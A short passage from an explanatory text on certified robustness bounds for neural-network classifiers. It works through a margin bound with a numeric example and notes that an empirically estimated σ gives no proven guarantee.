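where ρ is a chosen constant between √2 and 2. An input beyond σ has a margin of at least σ, so the margin is always at least the smaller of σ and t/ρ.

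The weak point is σ, which depends on how small the gradient gets near the boundary and how strongly the function curves. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the true margin is 0.794 and t is 0.832. With ρ = 1.5, dividing t by ρ gives 0.555, but the formulas guarantee a σ of only 0.125, so the proven bound is 0.125. For a trained network, finding σ would require knowing the gradient and curvature along the whole boundary. Brau and colleagues therefore also estimated σ from experiments and checked that strong attacks found no adversarial examples closer than the resulting bounds. A bound that uses an estimated σ is not proven, and the check relies on the same kind of search whose error the bound is meant to limit.
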